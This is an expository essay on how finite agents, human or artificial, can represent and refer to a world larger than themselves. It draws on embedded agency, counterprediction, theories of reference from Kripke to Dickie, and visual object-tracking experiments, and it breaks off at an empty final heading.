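# How limited agents can refer to, represent and act well toward things they cannot fully model

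## Can an agent hold a complete model of its world?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a bird, a robot or a chess program. Every agent has a finite memory, and nearly every agent's surroundings contain far more detail than it can store. People still think about distant cities, the insides of stars and one another, and they act on those thoughts with fair success. Philosophers of language have long asked how a word or a thought refers to a particular thing, and philosophers of science have asked how a simplified theory can be right. Perception researchers, information theorists and decision theorists face versions of the same problem, as do robotics engineers, because a robot has to act on a model that leaves out most of its surroundings.

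A street map illustrates most of the terms used here. A *representation* is an object, or a state of a mind or machine, that stands for something and guides inference or action about it. A map of Leeds is a representation, and the city is its *target*. *Reference* is the relation between a label, such as "Park Row", and the particular street it picks out. This relation holds even when the map is wrong. If the printer put Park Row a block too far north, the label still refers to Park Row, which is why the map counts as wrong about that street. *Accuracy* is how well what the map shows matches the city, always in stated respects and to a stated degree. For example, the junctions may be right to within ten metres while every flight of steps is missing. *Adequacy for a purpose* means being good enough to guide a given set of decisions. A map without steps will get most walkers to the station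 but may strand someone in a wheelchair.

We can ask three questions of any representation: what it is about, how accurate it is, and whether it is good enough to act on. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. A 1950 map of Leeds is still about Leeds, even if many of the streets have changed since. A flawless map of York is no use for getting around Leeds. A rough sketch of Leeds with all the distances wrong may be enough to find a pub.

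If an agent could have a complete and correct *world model*, much of this worry would be unfounded. A world model is an internal representation of an environment's states, how they change, or both. Here it means both unless otherwise stated.

### More worlds than memory states

A *state* is a complete specification of how something is at one moment. A memory of ten bits, each on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A world of twelve independent yes-or-no facts has 2¹² = 4,096. However the agent learns, each world state must leave its memory in one of the 1,024 memory states. Because there are four times as many world states as memory states, at least one memory state must correspond to at least four world states, and an agent in that memory state cannot tell from memory which of them the world is in.

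The worlds need not be divided evenly among the memory states. The agent could use 1,023 states for one world each and the last state for the remaining 3,073. It has some choice about which differences between worlds to lose, but it cannot keep them all. Each further fact doubles the average number of worlds per memory state, so with 32 facts the average is about four million.

A complete model of the world must include the agent as well as everything outside it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she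 is trying to change. To model it in every detail, she would have to model herself in every detail. That self-model would have to be as big as the whole of Emmy, and she would still have to model the rest of the world.

Much of the standard theory of rational action describes agents like Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learner, which considers every computable environment and discards those that its observations rule out. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Emmy is part of her world, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it. She therefore cannot assume realizability, which means that the truth is among the hypotheses a learner starts with.

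### Short laws and self-describing programs

In the counting argument, the twelve facts were independent. If laws instead tie them together so that only 1,000 of the 4,096 combinations can occur, ten bits are enough to give each possible world its own memory state.

Short rules can generate a vast world. The mathematician John Conway published the Game of Life in 1970. Its world is an infinite grid of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rules fit in two sentences, yet *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Life can simulate any computer program, and uses it as an example of a world large enough to contain agents. Someone who knows the rules and a simple starting pattern has, in one good sense, a complete description of everything that will ever happen on the grid.

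Most conceivable worlds have no description much shorter than themselves. For example, only 1,023 strings of bits are shorter than ten bits, so at most 1,023 of the 4,096 possible twelve-bit worlds could have a description that short, whatever the code. But a world's size does not determine whether it is an exception, and an agent in a lawful world with a simple beginning might have room for the whole description.

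Nor does the agent's own presence rule this out. Consider the following instruction:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries out the instruction produces a complete copy of it. The quoted half is used twice, once as text to copy and once as text to copy inside quotation marks, so the instruction never needs to contain a full copy of itself. Programmers call this quining, and any ordinary programming language allows it. Demski and Garrabrant use it to write a small agent program and a small universe program that refer to each other. The remark about the agent's head is therefore true of a model that has every part laid out separately and ready to consult, but not of descriptions in general.

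Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example of how information can determine an answer without the person who has it knowing that answer. If you multiply two huge prime numbers and tell someone the product, the product uniquely determines the primes, but the listener still doesn't know what they are. Likewise, an agent that knew the laws and starting state of its world would not thereby know what will happen next Tuesday.

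### The box that does the opposite

More computing power would narrow the gap between an agent's model and its world but not close it, even if the past strictly determined the future. The clearest demonstration is a device that philosophers have discussed since Karl Popper and Michael Scriven raised the problem in the mid-twentieth century. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes it as a box with a red light and a green light. The device, which is easy to build, takes in a prediction of which light it will flash and then flashes the other one.

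Suppose a predictor with perfect knowledge of the box has to announce what the box will do. Let *f* be the box's rule, so that *f*(green) = red and *f*(red) = green. A correct announcement would be a colour *c* for which *f*(*c*) = *c*, and there is none. Unlimited data and time would not help, because the announcement is one of the causes of the flash. To work out the flash, the predictor must first work out its own announcement, which then gives it a reason to change that announcement.

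A bystander who overhears the announcement can easily forecast the box's flash, and so can a predictor that keeps its forecast in a sealed envelope. A predictor fails when its own forecast affects the event. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a cartographer tries to draw the final route of a road while the builders look at each map and deliberately build a different route. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* quotes a remark from Rudy Rucker's notes in which Kurt Gödel imagined a complete theory of human behaviour and concluded that "such a theory exists, but that no mischievous person will learn it".

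In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intellect which knew every force and every position could calculate the entire future, which would include the flash of the small box. Ismael argues that even if determinism is true, no part of the world could be that intellect. It would have to know where all the particles are and that there are no others, because one more unseen body could change the outcome. An insider can keep collecting facts forever without establishing that it has them all. Special relativity strengthens the argument, because some of the influences that will reach the box before it flashes start in places from which light has not yet reached the predictor.

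Wolpert's result is more general. He represents a predicting device by two functions of the whole history *u* of the universe. *X*(*u*) is the question the device takes up, and *Y*(*u*) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device *infers* a quantity Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can have, there is a question *x* such that in every history where *X*(*u*) = *x*, the answer *Y*(*u*) is 1 exactly when Γ(*u*) = γ. No device can infer the opposite of its own answer, Γ(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), because for γ = 1 it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no. Wolpert shows that observation, memory and control share this structure with prediction, and that limits of this kind hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices more powerful than any computer. A second device may be able to infer what the first cannot, but there will be other quantities that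 it cannot infer.

How much a prediction affects what it predicts depends on the subject. The tides of New Zealand, Ismael's example, do not respond to forecasts, but elections and stock markets do, because voters and traders act on published predictions. The effect can also help a predictor. For example, an oracle asked what answer it is about to display cannot be wrong, whatever it displays.

### The big world hypothesis

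In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which an agent learns from reward), published what they call the big world hypothesis. Javed had presented it in a talk a year earlier. According to a summary of the talk by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and the agent could not represent the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) even with infinite data.

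This is an empirical claim about many problems. It doesn't hold for noughts and crosses, because a cheap computer can store perfect play. Where it does hold, designers should aim for an agent that keeps adjusting a rough answer to its current situation, since it cannot store the final one. A traveller does the same when learning the streets around this week's hotel and forgetting last week's. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the design problem as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. Not everyone expects this limit to last. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts the claim with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that deep neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

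Earlier work usually built the hypothesis into experiments by capping the agent's memory or computing time. Lewandowski and colleagues object that such caps are arbitrary and hold back the scaling that has driven much of the progress in machine learning. In their 2025 version, the agent is limited because it is a program running inside its environment, as a pattern of cells might run a program inside the Game of Life. Some of its cells receive input, some produce output, and the rest hold its internal state. The environment's size is unbounded, but the agent occupies a finite patch of it. They prove that the size of this patch bounds what the agent can do. A larger patch raises the bound, but there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot produce.

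They also give the agent a goal, *interactivity*, which is roughly to behave in ways that are complex on their own but predictable from the agent's past. The form they can compute is the prediction error of a frozen copy of the agent minus the error of the agent that keeps learning. They prove that an agent with this goal is limited by its capacity, and that if it ever stops learning, it does worse than it could. The result about learning depends largely on the choice of goal. An agent that has stopped learning is identical to its frozen copy, so it scores zero by construction, whereas a thermostat with a fixed target has no comparable reason to keep learning.

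Their experiment is still instructive because it leaves out the outside world. The agent observed only its own actions. Its score depended on internal weights that it could not see and that its learning kept changing, so it faced a small version of Emmy's problem. Agents whose action-choosing networks had only linear layers sustained their interactivity, and deeper networks reached higher levels. Agents with the usual nonlinear layers collapsed into behaviour with no predictable structure.

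### Maps at full size

Even if an agent had a complete copy of its world, it would still have to find the parts relevant to its task. Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893) describes a map as large as the country it depicts, which has never been unrolled because farmers objected that it would block the sunlight. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "On Exactitude in Science" (1946), an empire's cartographers make a similar map, and later generations abandon it to the weather. Besides being hard to store, such a map would not help a lost walker. She would have to search it street by street, just as she would search the city, and pick out the few streets that matter for her route. The cartographer of a pocket map has already done most of that selection.

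Alfred Korzybski, who introduced the phrase "a map is not the territory" in a 1931 paper, thought that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's. A street map can share the structure of a city's streets, such as which ones meet and in what order, while leaving out nearly everything else in the city.

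## How can a thought be about something the thinker mostly gets wrong?

Many people believe that Christopher Columbus was the first person to realize that the earth is round and the first European to land in America. Both beliefs are false, since Greek astronomers knew the earth's shape and Norse sailors reached America centuries before Columbus. But they are still false beliefs about Columbus rather than true beliefs about some Greek or Norseman, just as the misprinted map of Leeds was wrong about Park Row rather than right about the next street.

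Philosophers have mostly approached the problem through proper names, since nothing in the sound of "Columbus" connects it to a man from Genoa. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell thought that speakers make the connection by associating a name with a description. A speaker might associate "Aristotle" with "the teacher of Alexander the Great", and the name then refers to whoever fits that description. *Kripke's attack on descriptivism* (Speaks 2005) lists the attractions of this *description theory*, or descriptivism. The theory explains how people can name a planet without going there. It also explains why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" told people something new, even though both names refer to Venus. People associated one name with a light in the evening sky and the other with a light in the morning sky. And the theory makes sense of the question whether Aristotle existed by treating it as the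 question whether anyone fits the description.

Different people know different things about Aristotle, so later descriptivists such as John Searle and Peter Strawson replaced the single description with a cluster. The speaker's beliefs are weighted, and the name refers to whatever satisfies a weighted majority of them. If nothing does, or if several things do equally well, the name refers to nothing. A speaker can therefore be wrong about Aristotle on a few points but not on most, because the name would then refer to somebody else or to nobody.

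### Feynman and Gödel

The Columbus example comes from *Naming and Necessity*, lectures Saul Kripke gave at Princeton in 1970. He argues that a name cannot mean the same as a description, because Aristotle would still have been Aristotle if he had gone into another line of work. A description might still determine who the name refers to. Kripke argues against this weaker claim with cases of ignorance and cases of error.

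Kripke's example of ignorance is a man in the street who has heard of Richard Feynman but, when asked who he is, says only "a physicist or something". That description fits thousands of people, including Feynman's fellow physicist Murray Gell-Mann, so on the description theory the name should refer to nobody when this man uses it. Kripke thinks it still refers to Feynman. A more specific description does not always help. Many people can say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but if you ask them what that theory is, they say it is Einstein's.

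Suppose all someone has heard about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, a famous theorem of logic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt really did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was given the credit. The description then fits Schmidt, so on the description theory, someone who says "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is talking about Schmidt, and what they say is true. Kripke replies that they are talking about Gödel and that what they say is false. The story is invented, but there are real cases like it. Most people who have heard of Giuseppe Peano know him as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for arithmetic. Richard Dedekind apparently discovered them first, but these people are still talking about Peano when they use his name.

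A descriptivist might reply that "Gödel" refers to the man to whom people attribute the theorem. Kripke has two objections. First, suppose most people learn to credit Dedekind with the Peano axioms, but one speaker has missed the news. On the descriptivist's view, this speaker's "Peano" would now refer to Dedekind, but the speaker still has a false belief about Peano. Second, the reply is circular, because people cannot attribute a theorem to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it" unless their word "Gödel" already refers to him.

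Kripke allows that descriptions sometimes fix reference. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. If Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he used the name for whichever planet was causing certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets.

### From one speaker to the next

Kripke instead explains reference through the name's history. It begins with what he calls a baptism, in which someone gives the name to a thing, usually by pointing at it and sometimes by describing it. Others learn the name and pass it on, forming a chain in which each person must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition and starts a new chain. If everyone in the chain meets it, a later speaker refers to the thing originally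 named, even if what she believes about it is false and she has forgotten where she heard the name.

Keith Donnellan published a similar view in 1970, and he had already pointed out that even a description can pick out someone who doesn't fit it. A party guest who asks about "the man drinking champagne" may mean a particular man whose glass holds sparkling water. Kripke notes that the guest would drop the description on learning the truth, whereas people who learned of Gödel's fraud would stop calling him the author of the theorem but go on calling him Gödel.

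Kripke said he was offering a better picture than descriptivism, without giving exact conditions for reference, and his examples show why those conditions are hard to state. A causal chain may connect "Santa Claus" with a historical saint, yet children who use the name probably don't refer to the saint. A teacher who needs a name for an imaginary man who squared the circle says "George Smith", which happens to be his neighbour's name, but his pupils probably don't now have a false belief about the neighbour. A causal connection is therefore not enough, and speakers must also intend to keep the same reference. Since that intention already involves reference, Kripke's account explains how reference passes between people but does not reduce it to something else.

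### Water, elms and experts

Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, extended the argument from names to general words. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water under normal conditions but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Twin Earth's English speakers call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings, including matching beliefs about what each calls "water". But Oscar₁'s word refers to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ. If Oscar₁ visited Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water", he would be mistaken, although his scientific community would take about fifty years to discover this.

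The difference comes from how people teach the word "water". A speaker points at some liquid and in effect says that water is this and anything that is the same liquid. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their chemistry, which the speaker need not know. She does have to be right that the sample is the same liquid as most of what her community calls water. If the glass contains gin, she does not intend the definition to stand.

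A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Oscar is hard to imagine, since human bodies are largely water. Putnam has an everyday example that avoids this difficulty. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms and "beech" to beeches, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart. He concludes that "meanings" are not in the head. He calls this reliance on other speakers the division of linguistic labour. Many people who buy, sell or wear gold need to use the word "gold", but only a few need to know how to test for the metal. Putnam compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use.

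One reply is that experts matter only because the layperson means to use the word as they do, so something in the layperson's own mind still settles what the word refers to. That may well be true of "elm", but it doesn't explain what "water" referred to in 1750, when there were no experts to rely on.

### How a name can move

In 1973 Gareth Evans raised the best-known difficulty for the causal account. "Madagascar", or an earlier form of it, was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard from sailors and took it for the name of an island. He meant to use the name as the sailors did, and his readers meant to use it as he did, so every link in the chain back to the mainland satisfies Kripke's condition. Yet the name now refers to the island. Evans also imagined a nurse who accidentally switches two babies after their mothers have named them. If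 nobody ever notices, "Jack" will refer to the man everyone comes to know by that name, although it was first given to the other baby.

Evans's solution was that a name refers, roughly, to the main source of the information its users associate with it. What people now believe about Madagascar comes overwhelmingly from the island, so the name refers to the island. In Kripke's example, the belief that Gödel proved the theorem comes from Gödel's false claim, not from Schmidt, so Evans agrees with Kripke that "Gödel" refers to Gödel.

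Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, defends the causal theory in a different way. People can baptize something without meaning to, and whether they have done so may depend on what happens later. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" became the first instance of scat only because other singers took up the style. Similarly, a mistaken use of a name becomes a baptism if it is the first significant step towards a lasting practice of using the name for the new thing. In a simplified version of the history, Michaelson attributes this step to the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias, who came upon the island around 1500 with a map that showed a large island called Madagascar off the African coast. He does not attribute it to Polo, who had never seen the island and could not single it out from others in the region. A drawback of this solution is that nobody present at an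 utterance may be able to know what it refers to, since that can depend on what later speakers do.

The real history is more complicated. Burgess (2014), in *Madagascar revisited*, dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century. He explains the contrast with Gödel by distinguishing attitudes towards a particular thing (*de re*) from attitudes towards whatever fits some condition (*de dicto*). Sailors off the island's coast could intend to speak of that particular island, but people who know only the story of the theorem have never had such an intention towards Schmidt.

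A second difficulty arises at the baptism. Someone points at a cat and says, "This is Nana." The light reaching her eyes comes from the cat, but also from the side of the cat that faces her, from its fur, and from the cat as it is at that moment. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, since it concerns what she is naming the thing *as*. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defend a causal theory, answered that she must have some general category in mind, such as animal. Their answer brings some description back into the theory and requires her to be right that the thing is an animal. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, argues that the problem also affects Evans's account, since a main source of information is as hard to single out as the object of a baptism.

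### Putting the chain into the description

Descriptivists can try to accept all of these cases by taking the description that goes with "Gödel" to be "the person at the start of the chain of uses through which I got this name". In Kripke's story that person is Gödel, no matter who proved the theorem. The man in the street can refer to Feynman in the same way. David Lewis, Fred Kroon and Frank Jackson have defended versions of this view, known as causal descriptivism.

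Kripke discusses an ancestor of causal descriptivism. Strawson had suggested in a footnote that a speaker can identify whom he means by citing another speaker's reference. Kripke objects that people forget their sources or get them wrong. Suppose a man learned "Cicero" from Smith, who meant the orator, but now thinks he learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The description he would give, "the man Jones calls Cicero", fits the spy, but he is still talking about the orator. Causal descriptivists avoid this problem by describing the source only as "whoever I in fact got the name from".

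Robert Nozick pointed out to Kripke that a move like this can be made against any theory that explains reference in other terms. If the theory states the conditions for being a name's referent, then the referent fits the description "the thing that meets those conditions". Kripke answered that such a description would be nothing like the ones Frege and Russell had in mind. He also doubted that his own picture yielded one, because its links depend on intentions to preserve reference.

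Devitt and Sterelny object that the description is redundant. A four-year-old can talk about her grandmother's dog without any idea of chains of use. If the chain is enough for her to refer to the dog, adults don't need to describe it either. Putnam later raised a more general doubt, that a causal theory of reference is itself just more words in need of interpretation. But even if causal descriptivists can answer these objections, they concede most of what Kripke wanted, since on their view a speaker only has to be right about how she is connected to the referent.

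### Knowing which thing it is

Evans thought that causal chains made reference too easy. He imagined a man in a pub who overhears people talking about someone called Louis and asks, "What did Louis do then?" His question clearly refers to the Louis they are discussing. Years later, after he has forgotten the conversation, he uses the name in a confused remark. An unqualified causal theory implies that he is still referring to that Louis, which Evans found incredible.

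In *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after his death, Evans defended what he called Russell's principle: to think about a thing, one must know which thing one is thinking about. He took this to mean that the thinker must be able to distinguish the thing from all others, for example by perceiving it now, being able to recognize it, or knowing some fact true of it alone. Suppose someone sees a steel ball one day and an exactly similar ball the next, then loses all memory of the first. Years later he thinks about "that ball". His memory comes from the second ball, but Evans held that this causal link is not enough to make his thought a thought about the second ball.

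An ordinary person cannot distinguish Feynman from Gell-Mann, so on the strict reading of Russell's principle they may be able to use Feynman's name in conversation without being able to think about him. That is hard to accept, since most people are in the same position with most historical figures. Kripke set a much lower standard for knowing who someone is. You know who Cicero is if you can say that he was a famous Roman orator. Michaelson, like many who favour the causal theory, regards a name as a tool that itself enables people to think about things they have never perceived and could not accurately describe. On that view, Russell's principle is either false or very easy to satisfy.

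### Unlucky to be wrong

Imogen Dickie's book *Fixing Reference* keeps part of Evans's demand but doesn't require the thinker to be able to pick out the object. *The Theory of Reference is Retro-chic*, Dickie's short introduction to the book, compares thought to a telescope. A telescope focused on a star can deliver false information about it because of a dusty mirror or a cloud of cosmic dust, but without such bad luck the information will match the star. Dickie calls the corresponding relation between a thinker and an object *cognitive focus*.

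She begins with two principles, one connecting aboutness with truth and the other connecting truth with justification. The first is that a belief that *a* is *F* is true if and only if the object it is about is *F*. The second is that if your belief is justified, you will be unlucky if it is not true. Together they imply that if your belief that *a* is *F* is justified and is about some object *o*, you will be unlucky if *o* is not *F*.

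This shows that justified beliefs about an object will match it unless the thinker is unlucky. The converse needs a separate argument, which Dickie also gives. Her full principle is roughly that a body of beliefs is about *o* if and only if *o* is the unique object whose properties the thinker will be unlucky to get wrong, given how she justifies those beliefs.

The simplest case is perception. You watch a grapefruit roll across a table and think that it is orange and about to fall. Dickie's *'This'* adds the empirical claim that beliefs formed by attending to an ordinary material object reliably match that object. Perceivers can keep attending to one thing as it moves and changes, so your beliefs converge on the grapefruit. This also suggests an answer to the *qua* problem. The belief that the thing will hit the floor in a second is reliably true of the grapefruit, but not of the grapefruit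 as it is at this moment.

We usually form justified beliefs about the bearer of a name by carefully accepting what other people say. Someone who has picked up the name "Gödel" in the ordinary way will tend to get Gödel's properties right, because what people say about him mostly derives from him. In Kripke's story, the speaker gets Gödel wrong through bad luck, because Gödel stole the manuscript.

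In *Descriptive names*, Dickie argues that when a description introduces a name, beliefs formed using the name can be about nobody, even if someone fits the description. For over a hundred years, scholars used "Geraint the Blue Bard" as a name for the unknown author of some songs in medieval Welsh. They thought he lived in the ninth century, and rival groups collected evidence that he was an apothecary, a minor aristocrat or a priest. In 1956 it emerged that Edward Williams, a notorious forger, had written the songs. Williams fits the description "the author of these songs", so on a description theory the scholars had many false beliefs about him. Dickie thinks their beliefs were about nobody, because they inferred the author's life from the songs on the assumption that the songs were medieval, and it would have been a spectacular coincidence if the results had matched Williams.

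Gödel's fraud leaves reference intact because, without the theft, the beliefs about Gödel would have been true of him. Williams's forgery destroys reference, even though the scholars seem to have been unlucky too, because without it they would have had no songs by Williams to study, and their methods would not have led them to the facts of his life. Dickie contrasts "Geraint" with "Tremulous Hand", the name scholars use for the unidentified author of around 50,000 thirteenth-century manuscript notes in a distinctive shaky handwriting. Those notes do come from one writer, and careful work on them tends to produce true beliefs about that writer.

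In *Cognitive Hunger*, Heck at first found the verdict on Geraint incredible but came to think it is probably right. Dickie also assumes that each kind of thought has its own "proprietary" means of justification, which overrides the others, as perception normally overrides testimony about an object in view. Heck questions how widely this holds, particularly when people know the bearer of a name personally and learn about that person in many ways.

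Heck's main objection concerns where justification comes from. Dickie cannot explain justification as a route to truth, because she explains truth partly in terms of aboutness and aboutness in terms of justification. She appeals instead to a basic need of the mind to represent things outside itself, a felt need somewhat like hunger. On her view, forming beliefs in response to perception is justified because this need guides the process and the process reliably satisfies it. Heck replies that most people in history have not had the leisure to feel such a need. He adds that it would not explain why someone attends to one object rather than another. A person watches a fly, for example, because its buzzing is annoying. Heck suggests that the need to represent grows out of needs such as food and shelter, because an animal that has to find food and get back to its young does better with a map of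 its surroundings.

### Asking the speakers

Heck credits Dickie with explaining, without relying on intuitions about cases, how names pass on their reference. Kripke relied heavily on such intuitions, and other philosophers mostly shared his. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues tested whether other people share them too. Earlier psychological work had suggested that when classifying things, Westerners attend more to causes and East Asians more to similarity, so the researchers predicted that Westerners would give Kripke's answer more often than East Asians.

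They gave four short stories, in English, to 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Two of the stories resembled the Gödel case. One was close to Kripke's own wording, and the other used names and events familiar to the Chinese students. After each of these two, the students had to say whether a speaker who used the name was talking about the person who really made the discovery or the person who took the credit. About 57% of the Western students' answers and 32% of the Chinese students' answers agreed with Kripke, a statistically significant difference. An earlier pilot study with different stories had found a similar gap.

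The other two stories resembled Kripke's case of the prophet Jonah, who may have been a real person even if nobody did what the Bible says he did. The two groups' averages on these stories, 1.23 and 1.32, did not differ significantly. The researchers suggested that the stories may have been too long, or that both groups were reluctant to interpret a speaker as talking about nobody.

Critics questioned both the language and the wording. In *Are Cantonese-speakers really descriptivists*, Lam (2010) gave Cantonese speakers new stories in Cantonese and did not find the difference. Machery and Stich (2010) replied with the original Gödel story in Chinese and again found many descriptivist answers. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood showed that the original question was ambiguous and that the ambiguity affected Western answers. Students could answer from the point of view of the speaker in the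 story, who does not know about the theft, or the narrator, who does. Later cross-cultural studies that controlled for this ambiguity still found a difference. Mallon, Machery and colleagues, in *Against Arguments from Reference*, stress that people also differ within each culture, as the nearly even split among the Rutgers students suggests.

The experiments test the Gödel case, which Stanley (2008) points out in *What Kripke Should have Said* is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory. Neither the Feynman case nor Putnam's elm example depends on it. Still, the experiments give a reason not to treat the Gödel verdict as obvious, particularly since the Western students were far from unanimous.

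### The least a thinker must get right

Causal theorists, causal descriptivists and Dickie all allow that most of a person's beliefs about a thing can be false, and none of them requires her to be right about any particular fact about it. They instead require a suitable connection to the thing. For Kripke, a speaker must have picked up the name from others and intend to use it as they did. For causal descriptivists, she must also have a true, if sketchy, idea of that connection. Dickie requires a way of forming beliefs that would get the object right, barring bad luck. Evans requires more than any of them, because he thinks a person must be able to tell the thing from everything else.

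Someone usually has to have been right about something, though not necessarily the current speaker. Whoever named Nana had to be looking at a cat rather than a shadow, and whoever taught the word "water" had to be pointing at water rather than gin. Later speakers can then use the words to refer without repeating that work, but this ability may be of little practical use on its own. Putnam could refer to elms, wonder whether they were dying out, and ask a gardener to plant one, but he could not have gone into a wood and cut down only the elms.

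## How do perceivers keep track of things they barely describe?

Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can keep track of a particular tree while walking round it. Perception seems to give people a kind of contact with a thing without their having to name it or describe it in much detail. Dickie bases an account of perceptual thought on this contact, using the example of the rolling grapefruit. Psychologists have measured how many things people can follow this way at once, and how little they know about those things while following them.

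### Ten identical crosses

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten white plus signs on a black screen. Between one and five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then the flashing stopped and all ten moved at random, while the students kept their eyes on a square in the middle of the screen. At least three seconds later, one of the signs briefly turned into a solid square, and the student had to press a key if that sign was a target.

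Once the flashing stopped, the targets looked exactly like the other signs. Remembering where they started would not have helped, because all the signs had moved since. Only their history distinguished the targets, so a student who reliably gave the right answer must have followed them. With five targets, the students caught 85.6% of the target flashes.

They might have managed this by attending to one target at a time, noting its position, and later returning to whatever was nearest that position. The second experiment was meant to defeat this method. Four of eight objects were targets, they moved faster, and each always had another object within 1.5 degrees, roughly the width of a finger at arm's length. Pylyshyn and Storm simulated the one-at-a-time method on the same animations. Even with the fastest speed of attention reported in the literature, it would have scored below 20%, and guessing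 could have raised that to about 40%. The eleven students in this experiment scored 87%.

The simulated beam had to sweep across the space between targets. If attention can jump instead, a one-at-a-time method would do better, so the experiment does not prove that people track objects strictly in parallel. Either way, people keep track of several things they cannot tell apart by looks.

### Indexes and object files

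Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has a small stock of *visual indexes*, internal pointers that each attach to something in the scene and stay attached as it moves. He called them FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation", because they work rather like fingers. You can keep a finger on a beetle under a tablecloth without knowing that it is a beetle.

Pylyshyn also had a more general reason to believe in indexes. To see that a dot is inside a ring, the visual system must already have singled out that dot and that ring, or "inside" would have nothing to apply to. On this view, singling out comes before describing, whereas in the description theory of names, the description singles out the thing named.

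Later experiments tested how much people know about the objects they are tracking. In 2004 Pylyshyn gave each target its own number or its own starting corner. At the end of a trial, people could still separate the targets from the other objects, but they were much worse at reporting each target's number or starting corner. Brian Scholl, Pylyshyn and Steven Franconeri had earlier found that tracking an object made people better at reporting its position and direction of movement, but not its colour or shape.

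Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in 1992 that the visual system opens an *object file* for each thing it attends to. The file collects what the person learns about the thing and stays open while its contents change. They illustrated this with the crowd that sees something in the sky and shouts that it's a bird, then a plane, then Superman, but is talking about the same thing throughout.

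In one set of experiments, letters appeared briefly inside two shapes and vanished, and then the shapes moved. When one of the letters reappeared in a shape, people named it faster if it had earlier been in that shape than if it had been in the other. They had seen both letters equally recently, so the advantage must have come from a record that travelled with the shape, called an object file. In Pylyshyn's terms, an index connects the file to its object. The index therefore determines which object the file is about, whether or not the file's contents are accurate.

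The object's location is the one thing the visual system still has to get roughly right from moment to moment. Pylyshyn and Storm kept the signs at least 0.75 degrees apart so that it was always clear which was which. When identical objects pass closer than the eye can resolve, a viewer may end up following the wrong one and have no way of finding out, much as nobody discovers the nurse's mistake in Evans's story of the switched babies.

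### How many at once?

Early research suggested a fixed limit of about four objects, which would make sense if there were about four indexes. *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking* gives a range of three to five and notes that people differ, with some evidence that people in occupations requiring good spatial abilities are better at tracking. But George Alvarez and Steven Franconeri reported in 2007 that people could follow as many as eight objects if they moved slowly enough, and perhaps only one if it moved very fast. They suggested that tracking draws on a flexible resource, and that faster targets need more of it. Others think speed makes tracking harder only because fast objects pass close to one another more often.

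Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, looked for the resource in the brain. Their 17 participants tracked four of eight red discs for four seconds. They identified all four correctly in 97% of trials at the lowest speed and 82% at the highest, which was almost three times as fast. The targets flickered at one rate and the other discs at another, so scalp electrodes could measure the brain's response to each group separately. The response to the targets was stronger, and this advantage did not shrink as the discs sped up. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, it did shrink when people tracked more targets.

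This suggests that adding targets dilutes attention, while increasing speed makes tracking harder in some other way. However, the researchers analysed brain responses only from successful trials, so they could not see what happens when someone loses a target. Perceivers now seem unlikely to have a fixed stock of four indexes, but the case for tracking without much description never depended on that number.

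### Looking again

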